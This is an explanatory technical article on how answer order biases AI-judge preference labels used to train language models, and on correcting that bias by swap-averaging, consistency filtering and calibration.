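# Correcting answer-order effects in AI-generated preference labels: swap-averaging, consistency filtering and calibration

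## What an AI preference label is and how answer order distorts it

An AI preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a language model picked as better. Developers collect these labels in bulk and train other language models on them. The practice comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each response, and the model being trained (the policy) learns to write responses that score well. In the AI version, a language model called the judge compares the responses. Saying that a judge "prefers" response A means only that it assigns more probability to the answer that stands for A.

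AI preference labels are attractive mostly because they cost less than human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that labelling with a language model is more than ten times cheaper than human annotation. They also found little loss in quality when summarising Reddit posts. Human evaluators preferred a policy trained on AI labels to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant.

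The judge's prompt has to present the two responses in some order, and that order can change the verdict. In their survey of language-model judges, *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note that one can easily manipulate a judge's ranking just by rearranging the candidates. Such a change carries no information about which response is better, but it still affects the label and any model trained on it.

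### From two responses to a trained model

Lee and colleagues describe their pipeline in enough detail to follow a single label through it. Take a Reddit post and two candidate summaries, A and B. The judge's prompt opens with a preamble that sets out the task, may continue with a few worked examples, then gives the post and the two summaries, and closes with a stub such as "Preferred Response=". The next token ought to be "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues do not wait for the judge to write one. They read off the log-probabilities of both tokens and pass them through a softmax, which turns them into two probabilities that sum to one. If "1" gets 0.6 and "2" gets 0.4, and A stood in position 1, the label is 0.6 for A. (In the variant that agreed best with human raters on summaries, the judge first writes out its reasons, and these go into the prompt ahead of the final question.)

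The token gives a position, which the pipeline maps back to a response. A judge with no order effect should therefore change its answer from "1" to "2" when the summaries swap places. A judge that answers "1" both times has picked summary A once and summary B once.

The 0.6 in this example is a soft label. A hard label keeps only the winner, so A gets 1 and B gets 0. Lee and colleagues chose soft labels because they carry more information. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that one response beats the other. Under this definition, a soft label can also be calculated by collecting several hard verdicts on the same pair and taking the fraction that went to A.

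Next comes the reward model, a network that reads a prompt with one response and outputs a single number r. Training adjusts the network to reduce a cross-entropy loss, which for one pair with label q (the probability that the label gives to A) is

−[ q · log σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q) · log σ(r_B − r_A) ]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a hard label, q = 1, the second half disappears and the loss falls for as long as the network pushes r_A further above r_B. With a soft label the loss on that pair has a minimum at a finite distance, where σ(r_A − r_B) equals q. For q = 0.6 that means r_A − r_B ≈ 0.41. So a soft label sets a target for how far apart two scores should be, and any error in q moves the target. Once the reward model has its scores, reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn high ones.

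Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) can replace the reward r. Here π(y) is the probability the policy gives to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from that reference. The loss is otherwise the one above, and *C2-DPO* (2025) derives ordinary DPO as exactly this cross-entropy with hard labels.

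DPO can also train on soft labels. With the plain cross-entropy loss, a label near one half pulls the two responses towards equal reward. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* proposes a variant that multiplies the reward difference by 2q − 1 inside the loss, so a pair labelled q = 0.5 has no effect on training. On a dataset of everyday planning tasks, DPO with hard labels beat PaLM 2-L's plans in 83% of comparisons, compared with 76% for soft labels in the plain cross-entropy and 85% for the variant. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and scored the outcome, so the absolute numbers are hard to interpret, but the ranking suggests that the effect of a label of one half depends on the loss.

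### One number per response

Both routes rest on the same assumption. As Rafailov and colleagues put it, some latent reward generates the preferences: a number attached to each response, which nobody observes directly and which is supposed to explain all the comparisons. The usual link between the number and the comparisons is the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

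Suppose three summaries have latent rewards of 1.5 (A), 1.0 (B) and 0 (C). A beats B with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, B beats C with probability σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73, and A beats C with probability σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

Converting these probabilities to log-odds shows how they are related. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.62 corresponds to odds of about 1.65 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 0.5. Zero means an even chance, positive numbers favour A, negative numbers favour its rival, and σ converts log-odds back to probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B equal r_A − r_B, and Δ denotes this gap. In the example, the log-odds for A over B (0.5) and for B over C (1.0) add up to the log-odds for A over C (1.5). If one latent reward explains the labels, the log-odds must add up this way for every triple of responses, but in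 real comparisons they may not.

Preference probabilities depend only on the differences between latent rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a latent reward has no natural zero. It summarises the judge's comparisons, so it may not match human preferences. In *DIAL*, a method for correcting judges with a limited number of human comparisons, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) stress that a judge can differ systematically from people even after its order effect is removed.

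The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on r_A and r_B, not on where A appears in the prompt. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge prefers A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability that it prefers A when A comes second. The model therefore requires p₁ = p₂ for every pair.

### The order term

Judges violate this requirement, which is easy to see when the order is randomised. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used a dataset with random response order, in which people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. All three judges chose the second response significantly more often, and claude-sonnet-4.5 chose it in over 60% of cases.

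Statisticians met the same problem long before language models. In taste tests, as Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, point out, people may favour a sample simply because it comes first, and in sport the home team has an edge. Davidson and Beaver (1977) extended the Bradley–Terry model to cover such cases. Butler and Whelan write their version with a positive strength π for each competitor (e to the power of its latent reward) and a factor γ that multiplies the strength of whichever competitor comes first or plays at home. On the log-odds scale multiplying by γ becomes adding log γ. Call that quantity b, the order effect, and the model is

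p₁ = σ(Δ + b)  and  p₂ = σ(Δ − b)

A positive b favours the first response and a negative b the second. Cai and colleagues use the same convention, with a separate b for each judge. The scale varies between papers. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes the chess version with ±α/2, so his α is twice b. Comparing published figures without checking the scale can therefore lead to an error of a factor of two.

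For the earlier summaries A and B, with Δ = 0.5, a judge with b = 1 gives p₁ = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82 when A comes first and p₂ = σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38 when A comes second. The judge prefers A in one order and B in the other, although A has the higher latent reward in both. This change of preference after a swap is called a flip. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps, with b = 1 in every row.

| Gap Δ | σ(Δ), no order effect | p₁ (A first) | p₂ (A second) | Likelier winner |
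|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | whichever comes first |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.38 | whichever comes first |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 | A, then a coin toss |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.73 | A in both orders |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | A in both orders |

The likelier winner depends on the order exactly when Δ is smaller in size than b. This fits an observation in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that position bias is most pronounced when the two responses are close in quality. A constant b is enough to produce this pattern, because the same shift of 1 changes the probability a lot near 0.5 and very little near 0.98. Judges may also rely more on position when they are unsure, but the observation alone does not establish this. Under either explanation, order most affects close comparisons, meaning pairs whose gap is small next to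 the order effect or to the judge's own randomness.

A single flip can be weak evidence of an order effect, because a judge that samples its verdicts from its probabilities can also flip by chance. With Δ = 0.5 and no order effect, such a judge picks different responses about 47% of the time when asked once in each order. With b = 1, this rises to about 58%. If the pipeline always takes the likelier token, this randomness disappears, and under the model a flip means that |Δ| < |b|.

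Order bias in the labels also distorts reward-model training. Suppose a soft label comes from one order only. If A came first, q = 0.82 and training pushes the reward gap between A and B toward 1.5, three times the true gap. If A came second, q = 0.38 and training pushes the gap toward −0.5, which has the right size but the wrong sign. Labels from single orders can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, with the same rewards as before. The labels then have log-odds of 1.5 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. The first two add up to 3.5 for A over C, so no three rewards can reproduce all three labels, and the reward model can only fit a compromise.

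Shuffling the answers does not remove the order effect, since each label still carries a shift of b in one direction or the other. It does keep the shifts from all favoring the same model, which would be worse. If a pipeline always placed the newer model's response first, for example, every label would add b to the same side, and the loss could not distinguish that shift from a real difference in quality.

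How much this matters in practice depends on the size of b, which varies widely between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports fitted position terms from about −0.11 for one judge to −2.35 for another, where a negative term means the judge leans towards the second response.

The additive term assumes that the judge has the same b for every pair. Glickman doubts the equivalent assumption in chess, where stronger players may benefit more from moving first. His check on 11,802 decisive games between tournament players was inconclusive, with at most a slight rise in White's advantage at the top ratings. Butler and Whelan describe a looser model that gives each team its own home advantage by treating the same team at home and away as two separate competitors. That suits a league where every team plays many games. A preference dataset may show each response only once or twice, which is far too little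 to fit an order effect per response, so a single b per judge is the natural starting point even if the true effect varies between pairs.

### Four families of repair

Swap-averaging shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two results, as Lee and colleagues do with their soft labels. A stricter approach also asks twice but accepts a verdict only when the same answer wins in both orders. It either records a pair whose winner changes as a tie, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, or discards it (consistency filtering). Some pipelines gather more evidence on each pair, for instance by sampling several written rationales and averaging the resulting verdicts. The remaining methods estimate the order bias b from the judge's comparisons and subtract it, as Cai and colleagues do.

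All four repairs can make a dataset look less biased. Whether they also make it a better training set depends on whether the repaired labels fit one latent reward, as the cross-entropy loss in reward modelling and DPO assumes, and on what happens to the close comparisons. Answer order distorts the labels most in close comparisons, and a repair can also discard or distort the most information there about how the judge rated the responses themselves.

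## How large the order effect is

Published figures for the order effect range from almost no verdicts changing after a swap to more than 80%. Part of that spread comes from real differences between judges, and part comes from the pairs, because a judge with a fixed b changes its verdict more often when more of the comparisons are close. The rest comes from papers using similar names for different measures.

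### Three measures

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the two answers switch positions. The same-position rate is split into F, the share of pairs on which position 1 wins in both orders, and S, the share on which position 2 does. If the judge must name a winner, a changed verdict means that the same position won both times, so F + S equals the flip rate and the split adds only the direction of the flips. If the judge may also answer "tie", the two measures can differ, because a judge that calls a tie in one order and names a winner in the other has changed its verdict, although neither position won twice.

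The remaining measure is the fitted order effect b, which has a simple link to the same-position rate. If the judge draws its two verdicts independently, the additive model gives F = p₁(1 − p₂) and S = (1 − p₁)p₂ for any one pair. Dividing the first expression by the second makes the gap Δ cancel:

F / S = e^(2b), so b = ½ · ln(F / S)

With b = 1, position 1 wins in both orders about 7.4 times as often as position 2 does, whether the two responses are nearly equal or far apart. Because this ratio is the same for every pair, it also holds for the totals across a dataset. The flip rate, however, depends on how close the responses are.

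Some studies publish only the share of all verdicts that went to one position. With balanced orders and no ties, the share going to the second position is ½ + (S − F)/2, where S is the share of pairs on which the judge would choose the second response in both orders, and F is the same for the first response. Under these conditions, when claude-sonnet-4.5 chose the second response in over 60% of comparisons, S exceeded F by more than 20 points. The judge would therefore have chosen whichever response came second on at least a fifth of the pairs.

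### Flips without an order effect

For a judge with b = 0 that samples its verdicts, the probability of a chance flip is 2p(1 − p), where p = σ(Δ). This probability peaks at one half when the gap is zero, because each verdict is then equally likely to favor either answer. The table gives the probability of a flip for a sampling judge with no order effect, with b = 1, and with b = 4.7, which is about the largest effect in the recent measurements below. The sign of b does not affect these numbers.

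| Gap Δ | Flip chance, b = 0 | Flip chance, b = 1 | Flip chance, b = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

Going from no order effect to b = 1 raises the flip rate among close pairs by only about 11 percentage points, while F/S rises from 1 to 7.4. The flip rate is therefore a poor way to detect a moderate order effect. On a dataset of close pairs, even a judge with no order effect can have a flip rate near 50%.

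Without an order effect, a judge that chooses between two answers can flip on at most half of its pairs in expectation. If it can also answer "tie", independent random verdicts can be inconsistent on at most two thirds of pairs, which happens when all three answers are equally likely. A rate above these limits means that order affects the verdicts. Below them, the rate alone cannot separate order from noise. Asking the judge twice in the *same* order would separate them, because only noise can make those two verdicts differ.

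At temperature 0, a judge always outputs its most likely token, so swapping the answers flips its verdict only when |Δ| < |b|, that is, when its preference gap between the two answers is smaller than its order bias. Its flip rate is therefore the share of pairs in the dataset with gaps that small.

### The early measurements

A small experiment made the problem widely known. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark. The judge's prompt, which Zheng and colleagues had published with the benchmark in 2023, includes instructions to score each answer from 1 to 10 and not to let the order of the answers affect the judgment.

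That instruction did not work. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions when its answer came first and on 66 when its answer came second, so putting Vicuna second was enough to make it look like the better model. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 66 questions (82.5%), well above the two-thirds maximum expected from noise alone. GPT-4 changed its verdict less often, on 37 questions (46.3%), and favored the answer shown first. Vicuna won 41 questions when shown first and 19 when shown second.

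The GPT-4 figures also show how the measures differ. Moving Vicuna from second to first gained it a net 22 wins, but 37 verdicts changed, so some changes must have favoured the second position or involved a tie. When ChatGPT judged Vicuna against Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model, Vicuna won 30 times when first and 72 times when second. That difference of 42 equals the number of changed verdicts, so every change favoured the second position.

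Wang and colleagues concluded that stronger models are less sensitive to order. Lee and colleagues produced preference labels with PaLM 2, a family of Google models in several sizes, and similarly found that position bias was especially common in the smaller labelers. That was a sensible summary for the models of 2023, but it has held up only in part.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs in both orders, with ties allowed. It counted a judge as inconsistent on a pair unless the judge preferred the same answer both times or called a tie both times. Llama3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Only the Llama figure is above two thirds, the most that noise alone could produce.

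They then measured more judges on a benchmark called SAGE and found that model size was a poor guide to consistency. On its harder half, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was inconsistent on 81.5% of pairs, the smaller but newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 38.8%, and GPT-5-Chat on 43.6%. Extra training as a judge usually helped. Prometheus-7B-V2.0 was inconsistent on 59.2% of pairs, against 76.5% for the Mistral model it was built from. But JudgeLRM-3B, one of the six specialised judges, was less consistent than its base model.

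These are all inconsistency rates, and Feng and colleagues say that theirs mixes position bias with the judge's own randomness. Their scores hardly changed when they varied the sampling temperature. This is indirect evidence that random sampling did not cause most of the inconsistency, because if it had, a lower temperature should have reduced it. They also repeated the whole measurement ten times with two of the judges and got almost the same average each time. This is limited evidence, because an average over thousands of pairs can be stable even when the individual verdicts are not.

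*BayesJudge* shows the direction of the effect more clearly. It ran three judges at temperature 0 on pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset, with ties allowed, and published the same-position counts alongside the fitted effects. It adds its position term to one response's score and subtracts it from the other's, so the published values must be doubled to match the definition of b used here. Doubling turns −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35 into −0.22, −1.14 and −4.70. As a check, the fifth column below gives ½ · ln(F/S) computed from the published counts.

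| Judge | Pairs with a changed verdict | First position won twice | Second position won twice | b from the counts | Fitted b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | −1.16 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | −3.34 | −4.70 |

(The changed verdicts in neither same-position column are mixed cases, such as a tie in one order and a winner in the other.)

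For two judges, the fitted and count-based figures agree closely, considering that the fit also uses human labels and a prior. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count-based figure depends on a single pair, so one pair more or fewer would change it a lot. The effect is very large in either case. At b = −4.70, a response shown first needs a latent reward 4.7 higher than its rival's to have an even chance of winning. With no order effect, a response with that lead would win 99% of the time.

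*BayesJudge* calls DeepSeek-V4-Flash effectively position-invariant because the credible interval for its order effect includes zero. But a small lean towards the second response seems more likely than none. Among pairs where the same position won in both orders, the second won 68 and the first won 38. If the two positions were equally likely to win twice, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, which is not quite true because many share a source article.

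In the widest survey of judges, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, 18 of them open-weight models, on three public datasets of human preferences. Every judge saw every comparison in both orders. The fitted order effects varied substantially in size and sign, and they broadly tracked how often each judge changed its verdict after a swap. On the largest dataset, Chatbot Arena, the five most order-sensitive judges were Claude Haiku 4.5 and one open model each from the Mistral, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek families. These models differ widely in size, and the smallest has 1.5 billion parameters. Claude Haiku 4.5 also stands out in another study with different data and prompts, so a quirk of one prompt is unlikely to explain its order sensitivity.

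The fitted values from these two studies are not directly comparable. Cai and colleagues' model gives each chatbot one latent reward for all its answers (one number for Vicuna, for example), whereas *BayesJudge* gives each pair of summaries its own gap. The weaker chatbot writes the better answer on some prompts, so averaging over many prompts pulls the judge's probabilities towards one half and makes b look smaller than it is on any single pair. The studies also treat ties differently. Cai and colleagues drop them (between 6.6% and 11.1% of judgments, depending on the dataset) and note that a judge may call ties more often in one order than the other, in which case dropping them would hide part of its order effect.

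### Why close comparisons flip more

Wang and colleagues noticed early on that order matters more when the answers are closer in quality. With GPT-4 as judge, swapping the answers changed 46.3% of verdicts on Vicuna against ChatGPT, but only 5.0% on Vicuna against the weaker Alpaca. GPT-4's verdicts also depended heavily on order when the two answers' scores were at most 1 point apart, and were fairly stable when the gap was 3 points or more. GPT-4 gave those scores itself, so they are not an independent measure of quality, but the Alpaca comparison does not depend on them. According to Cai and colleagues' summary, *Judging the Judges* (2025), a systematic study of position bias by Shi and colleagues, also found that order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

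SAGE tests this more directly by varying where the answers come from. Each of its 650 questions has six answers, which make 15 pairs. In the easy half, the answers come from six models of very different ability, from Gemini-2.5-Pro down to Llama-3.2-1B. In the hard half, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six. A separate reward model gave the hard answers scores that were closer together, and human raters took 10.4 minutes per hard pair, compared with 7.3 minutes per easy pair.

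All thirteen judges in the main comparison changed their verdicts more often on the hard half. Their inconsistency ranged from 7.2% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) to 27.9% (Claude 3 Haiku) on the easy half, and from 25.0% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) to 57.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) on the hard half. The average rose from about 15% to about 41%. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash as the author of the hard answers, the inconsistency of the judge tested was 38.6% instead of 38.8%, so Gemini's writing style is not the cause.

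Hard comparisons, between responses of similar quality, matter more for preference labels. Feng and colleagues point out that a training pipeline often draws both responses from the same policy. Its pairs then resemble six answers from one model. Tests that compare strong chatbots with weak ones will make a judge seem safer to use for labelling than it is.

The additive model predicts this rise even if the judge doesn't change. A judge with b = 0.5 that always gives its more probable answer flips whenever the gap is smaller than 0.5 in either direction. If the gaps in a dataset follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, the judge flips on about 13% of pairs. If the standard deviation is 1, it flips on about 38%. These rates are close to the SAGE averages, but nobody has measured the gaps in SAGE on this scale, and the real judges differ from one another. The example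 shows only that the flip rate can almost triple while b stays constant.

Noise also produces more flips on close pairs. In the earlier table, the flip chance for a judge with b = 0 rises from 0.04 at a gap of 4 to 0.50 at a gap of zero. Nearly any judge should therefore show this increase, so it can't by itself show how much of the flipping comes from order. Measuring that requires the split between F and S, which Feng and colleagues do not report.

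On hard pairs in SAGE, DeepSeek-V3.1 was inconsistent on 21.4% of mathematics questions and 58.5% of questions that test precise instruction-following. In mathematics, Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent more often on the easy half (36.7%) than on the hard half (29.2%), the reverse of the usual pattern. Ties may explain some of this. If a strong model solves a problem correctly six times, a judge that is allowed to declare ties can call every pair a tie in both orders, which counts as perfectly consistent. In a pipeline that forces a choice, these nearly equal pairs would be the most exposed to order.

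### Human annotators

Feng and colleagues also ran the same test on 20 graduate-level annotators, using a sample of 50 questions. The annotators' inconsistency rate was 14.5% on easy pairs and 33.2% on hard ones. Seven of the thirteen model judges had at least slightly lower rates than the annotators on easy pairs. On hard pairs, only Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash had clearly lower rates, while Qwen3-235B was about the same as the annotators at 33.1%.

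The comparison is uneven because the study gave the two orders of each pair to different people, to stop annotators from remembering their earlier answers. A changed verdict can therefore mean that order mattered or that two people disagreed about the answers. Disagreement is surely a large cause. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, three researchers judged the same 80 pairs of answers, and on average each matched the majority verdict only 71.7% of the time, even though each had a vote in that majority. The 33.2% is better read as a measure of how often two qualified people differ than as a human order effect, and the order effect within one person is probably smaller.

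In the randomly ordered dataset behind *Automated Concept Discovery*, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while all three language-model judges leaned towards it. Individual people may still favour the first or second response, but these leanings largely cancel in a dataset with many annotators. A single judge's lean does not cancel, because the same judge labels the whole dataset.

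## Averaging the verdicts from both orders

A single judge's bias toward one answer position can cancel within each pair if the pipeline runs the judge in both orders and averages the two results, although it does not cancel across a dataset. Pipelines may average probabilities, log-odds, scores or bare verdicts, and when the order effect is large, this choice makes a large difference to the label.

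### Two queries, one soft label

Lee and colleagues query the judge twice for every pair. Take the summaries A and B from before, with a gap of 0.5, and a judge with b = 1:

1. The prompt lists A first. The softmax over the two answer tokens gives 0.82 for "1" and 0.18 for "2".
2. The prompt lists B first. Now "1" gets 0.62 and "2" gets 0.38.
3. In this second prompt "2" stands for A, so the pipeline credits the 0.38 to A and the 0.62 to B.
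4. The average for A is (0.82 + 0.38)/2 = 0.60, which makes the soft label [0.60, 0.40].
5. The reward model trains on that label, which asks for a gap of 0.40 between the two scores.

Lee and colleagues do not state step 3, but the method fails without it. Averaging the two probabilities of the token "1" directly would give 0.72. It would give 0.73 for two equally good summaries, which reflects only the judge's bias towards the first position. The mistake is easy to miss because 0.72 looks like an ordinary label.

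If the judge writes out its reasons before answering, it needs a separate rationale for each order, because a rationale about "Summary 1" refers to the wrong text after the swap. Swapping therefore doubles the compute needed for both the reasoning and the final answer.

The softmax can also hide a failure, because its two outputs look normal even if the judge put nearly all of its probability on other tokens. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, read decisions from open models in much the same way, but they first check how much probability the answer tokens had before rescaling. With one model, a prompt format error left the answer tokens with a 0.000 share of the probability, yet the answers still looked plausible.

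Lee and colleagues also measured how often swapping the answers changed the label. The largest PaLM 2 labeler chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, the small one on 21% and the extra-small one on 56%. On these pairs, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the small and extra-small models chose the second position 91% and 99% of the time. A judge with one fixed b that always names its likelier answer would choose the same position on all such pairs. The PaLM 2 models come close to this, so a single order effect per judge is a reasonable first description of them.

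### Averaging scores

Wang and colleagues average scores instead. In Balanced Position Calibration, the judge scores both responses from 1 to 10, k times in each order, so every response ends up with 2k scores. The response with the higher average wins. (They combine this with Multiple Evidence Calibration, in which the judge writes an explanation before each set of scores.)

Suppose A deserves an 8 out of 10 and B a 7, and the judge adds 2 points to whichever response comes first. With A first, A gets 10 and B gets 7. With B first, B gets 9 and A gets 8, so B wins. Averaged over both orders, A has 9 and B has 8, and the difference of 1 is correct because each response received the bonus once. The bonus cancels exactly as long as it is constant and no score goes over the maximum. If A deserves a 9 and B an 8, the cap at 10 cuts off part of A's bonus, and the averages are 9.5 and 9, so A still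 wins but by 0.5 instead of 1.

Wang and colleagues wanted only the winner, so they could ignore that error. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, used the same approach to produce training data. They collected nine responses to each of 18,500 prompts, had GPT-3.5 score every pair in both orders with Wang and colleagues' prompt, and recorded the response with the higher average as the winner. They trained their reward model on these hard labels, so a pair with averages of 8.5 and 8 counts as much as a pair with averages of 9 and 3. The only limit on how far apart training can push the two rewards is a cap that keeps every reward between -10 and 10.

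Human evaluators checked 500 of these pairs in each main category of prompt. The labels matched their judgments on 78% of pairs for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions. All the labels had gone through score averaging, so the remaining errors come mostly from GPT-3.5 failing to recognise correct answers. After training on the labels, the policy won more preference comparisons, but the share of its responses that evaluators found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points.

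### Log-odds against probabilities

Cai and colleagues work out what averaging recovers when the additive order model holds. The log-odds for A are Δ + b when A comes first and Δ − b when A comes second, so

½ · [(Δ + b) + (Δ − b)] = Δ  and  ½ · [(Δ + b) − (Δ − b)] = b

Averaging the log-odds returns the gap exactly, however large the order effect is, and half the difference between them returns the order effect itself. Averaging the probabilities, as Lee and colleagues do, gives something else:

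p_avg = ½ · [σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)]

This average does favour the right response. Both terms rise with Δ. At Δ = 0 they are σ(b) and σ(−b), which sum to one, so the average is exactly one half there and higher whenever A has the higher latent reward. But it is too close to one half. Cai and colleagues show that

p_avg − ½ = (σ(Δ) − ½) · (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

where t = tanh(b/2) and u = tanh(Δ/2). The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the fraction on the right is below one whenever b is not zero.

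If A's true reward exceeds B's by Δ = 1, the true probability that A is preferred is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. A judge that adds b = 2 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first gives A a probability of σ(3) ≈ 0.95 in first position and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 in second, which average to 0.61. The average is too low because the logistic curve flattens near 1, so the shift of 2 in A's favour adds only 0.22 to the probability, while the equal shift against A subtracts 0.46. A reward model that fits the label of 0.61 learns a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the correct gap.

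The table gives the reward gap that a probability-averaged label implies. The last column uses b = 4.7, about the size of the effect that *BayesJudge* fitted for Claude Haiku 4.5.

| True gap Δ | Learned gap, b = 1 | Learned gap, b = 2 | Learned gap, b = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 2.74 | 0.69 |

Averaging the verdicts from both orders loses a modest amount of information when the order effect is mild, but when the effect is very strong, nearly all the averaged labels are ties, even for responses that differ greatly in quality.

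Averaging shrinks small reward gaps by the largest proportion. According to Cai and colleagues, it multiplies a small gap by 1/cosh²(b/2), where b is the judge's order bias. This factor is 0.79 for b = 1 and 0.42 for b = 2. For gaps well above b, averaging subtracts a nearly constant log(cosh b), which is about 1.3 for b = 2. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would do little harm, because a developer can compensate for a rescaled reward by changing how strongly training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. But the factor varies between judges, so a dataset labelled by several judges would have several scales. It also depends on the size of the gap, so averaged probabilities generally fit no single latent reward exactly, as Cai and colleagues prove.

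Averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds always give the same hard label, whether or not the additive model is right. The averaged probability is above one half exactly when p₁ + p₂ > 1, or equivalently p₁ > 1 − p₂, which holds exactly when the two log-odds have a positive sum. In effect, the label comes from the order in which the judge was more confident.

Accuracy tests also cannot detect the shrinkage. Lee and colleagues round each soft label to a winner before comparing it with the human preference, so 0.61 and 0.73 get the same score.

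The averaged probability can be interpreted as the chance that this judge picks A when the order is random, and it is the right number for predicting the judge's verdicts in that setting. As a training label, though, it mixes the judge's order effect with its assessment of the two responses, and the reward model should learn only from the assessment.

### More than two options

The exact result for log-odds extends to longer lists. Zhang and colleagues ask a model to choose among K options under all K cyclic rotations of the list. Each rotation moves the last option to the top and the others down one place, so every option occupies every position exactly once. They then average each option's log-probabilities across the rotations and apply a softmax.

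Suppose the model's score for option i in position j is cᵢ + bⱼ, where cᵢ depends on the content and bⱼ on the position. Under rotation t, the log-probability of option i is cᵢ + bⱼ − log Zₜ, where j is the option's current position and Zₜ makes the probabilities sum to one. When the log-probabilities are averaged over all the rotations, the position terms add the same amount to every option, and so do the Zₜ terms. Both therefore cancel in the softmax, which gives the distribution based on the content scores alone. With K = 2 this is the earlier log-odds average, with b = b₁ − b₂. Averaging the probabilities does not cancel the position terms in this way.

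Zhang and colleagues add that models also favour certain labels, such as earlier letters of the alphabet. A pipeline can correct for this by dividing by an estimate of the preference. But if it estimates the preference separately for each layout and divides before averaging, an extra term remains after averaging unless the preference depends only on position. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the uncorrected log-probabilities.

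The larger problem is that the additive model is only approximate. If it were exact, reversing the list would change nothing after averaging. On two classification tasks with 20 options each, reversal changed 32.8% and 33.4% of answers before averaging, and 13.8% and 18.3% afterwards (means over eleven models). One likely reason is that rotation keeps most neighbours together, so an option's score can still depend on which options are next to it.

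With two options, the reversed list is one of the rotations, so averaging over both orders gives the same answer whichever order the user starts with. On a yes-or-no task about detecting prompt injections (hidden instructions in a model's input), the share of changed answers fell from 18.0% to zero. Averaging guarantees this result, so it is not evidence of better decisions. Mean accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.3%, but it improved for only 3 of the 7 models whose accuracy changed, which is consistent with chance. On the two tasks with 20 options, accuracy rose for all eleven models, by an average of 7.2 points on one task and 5.9 on the other. Preference labels resemble the two-option task. The figures come from an early technical report, and all the tasks have known right answers, so the results may not carry over to judgments of quality.

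### When the judge reasons first

Log-odds averaging needs trustworthy probabilities, which judges that write out their reasoning often do not provide. By the time such a judge reaches the final token, its reasoning has usually determined the verdict, so the token probability is close to 0 or 1. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9999 when A comes first and 0.001 when A comes second, the log-odds are 9.2 and −6.9, and their average corresponds to a label of 0.76. If the first probability were 0.999999, the label would be 0.97. The probability average is 0.50 in both cases. The log-odds label can therefore depend heavily on distant decimal places, which a small change in wording or numerical precision may alter.

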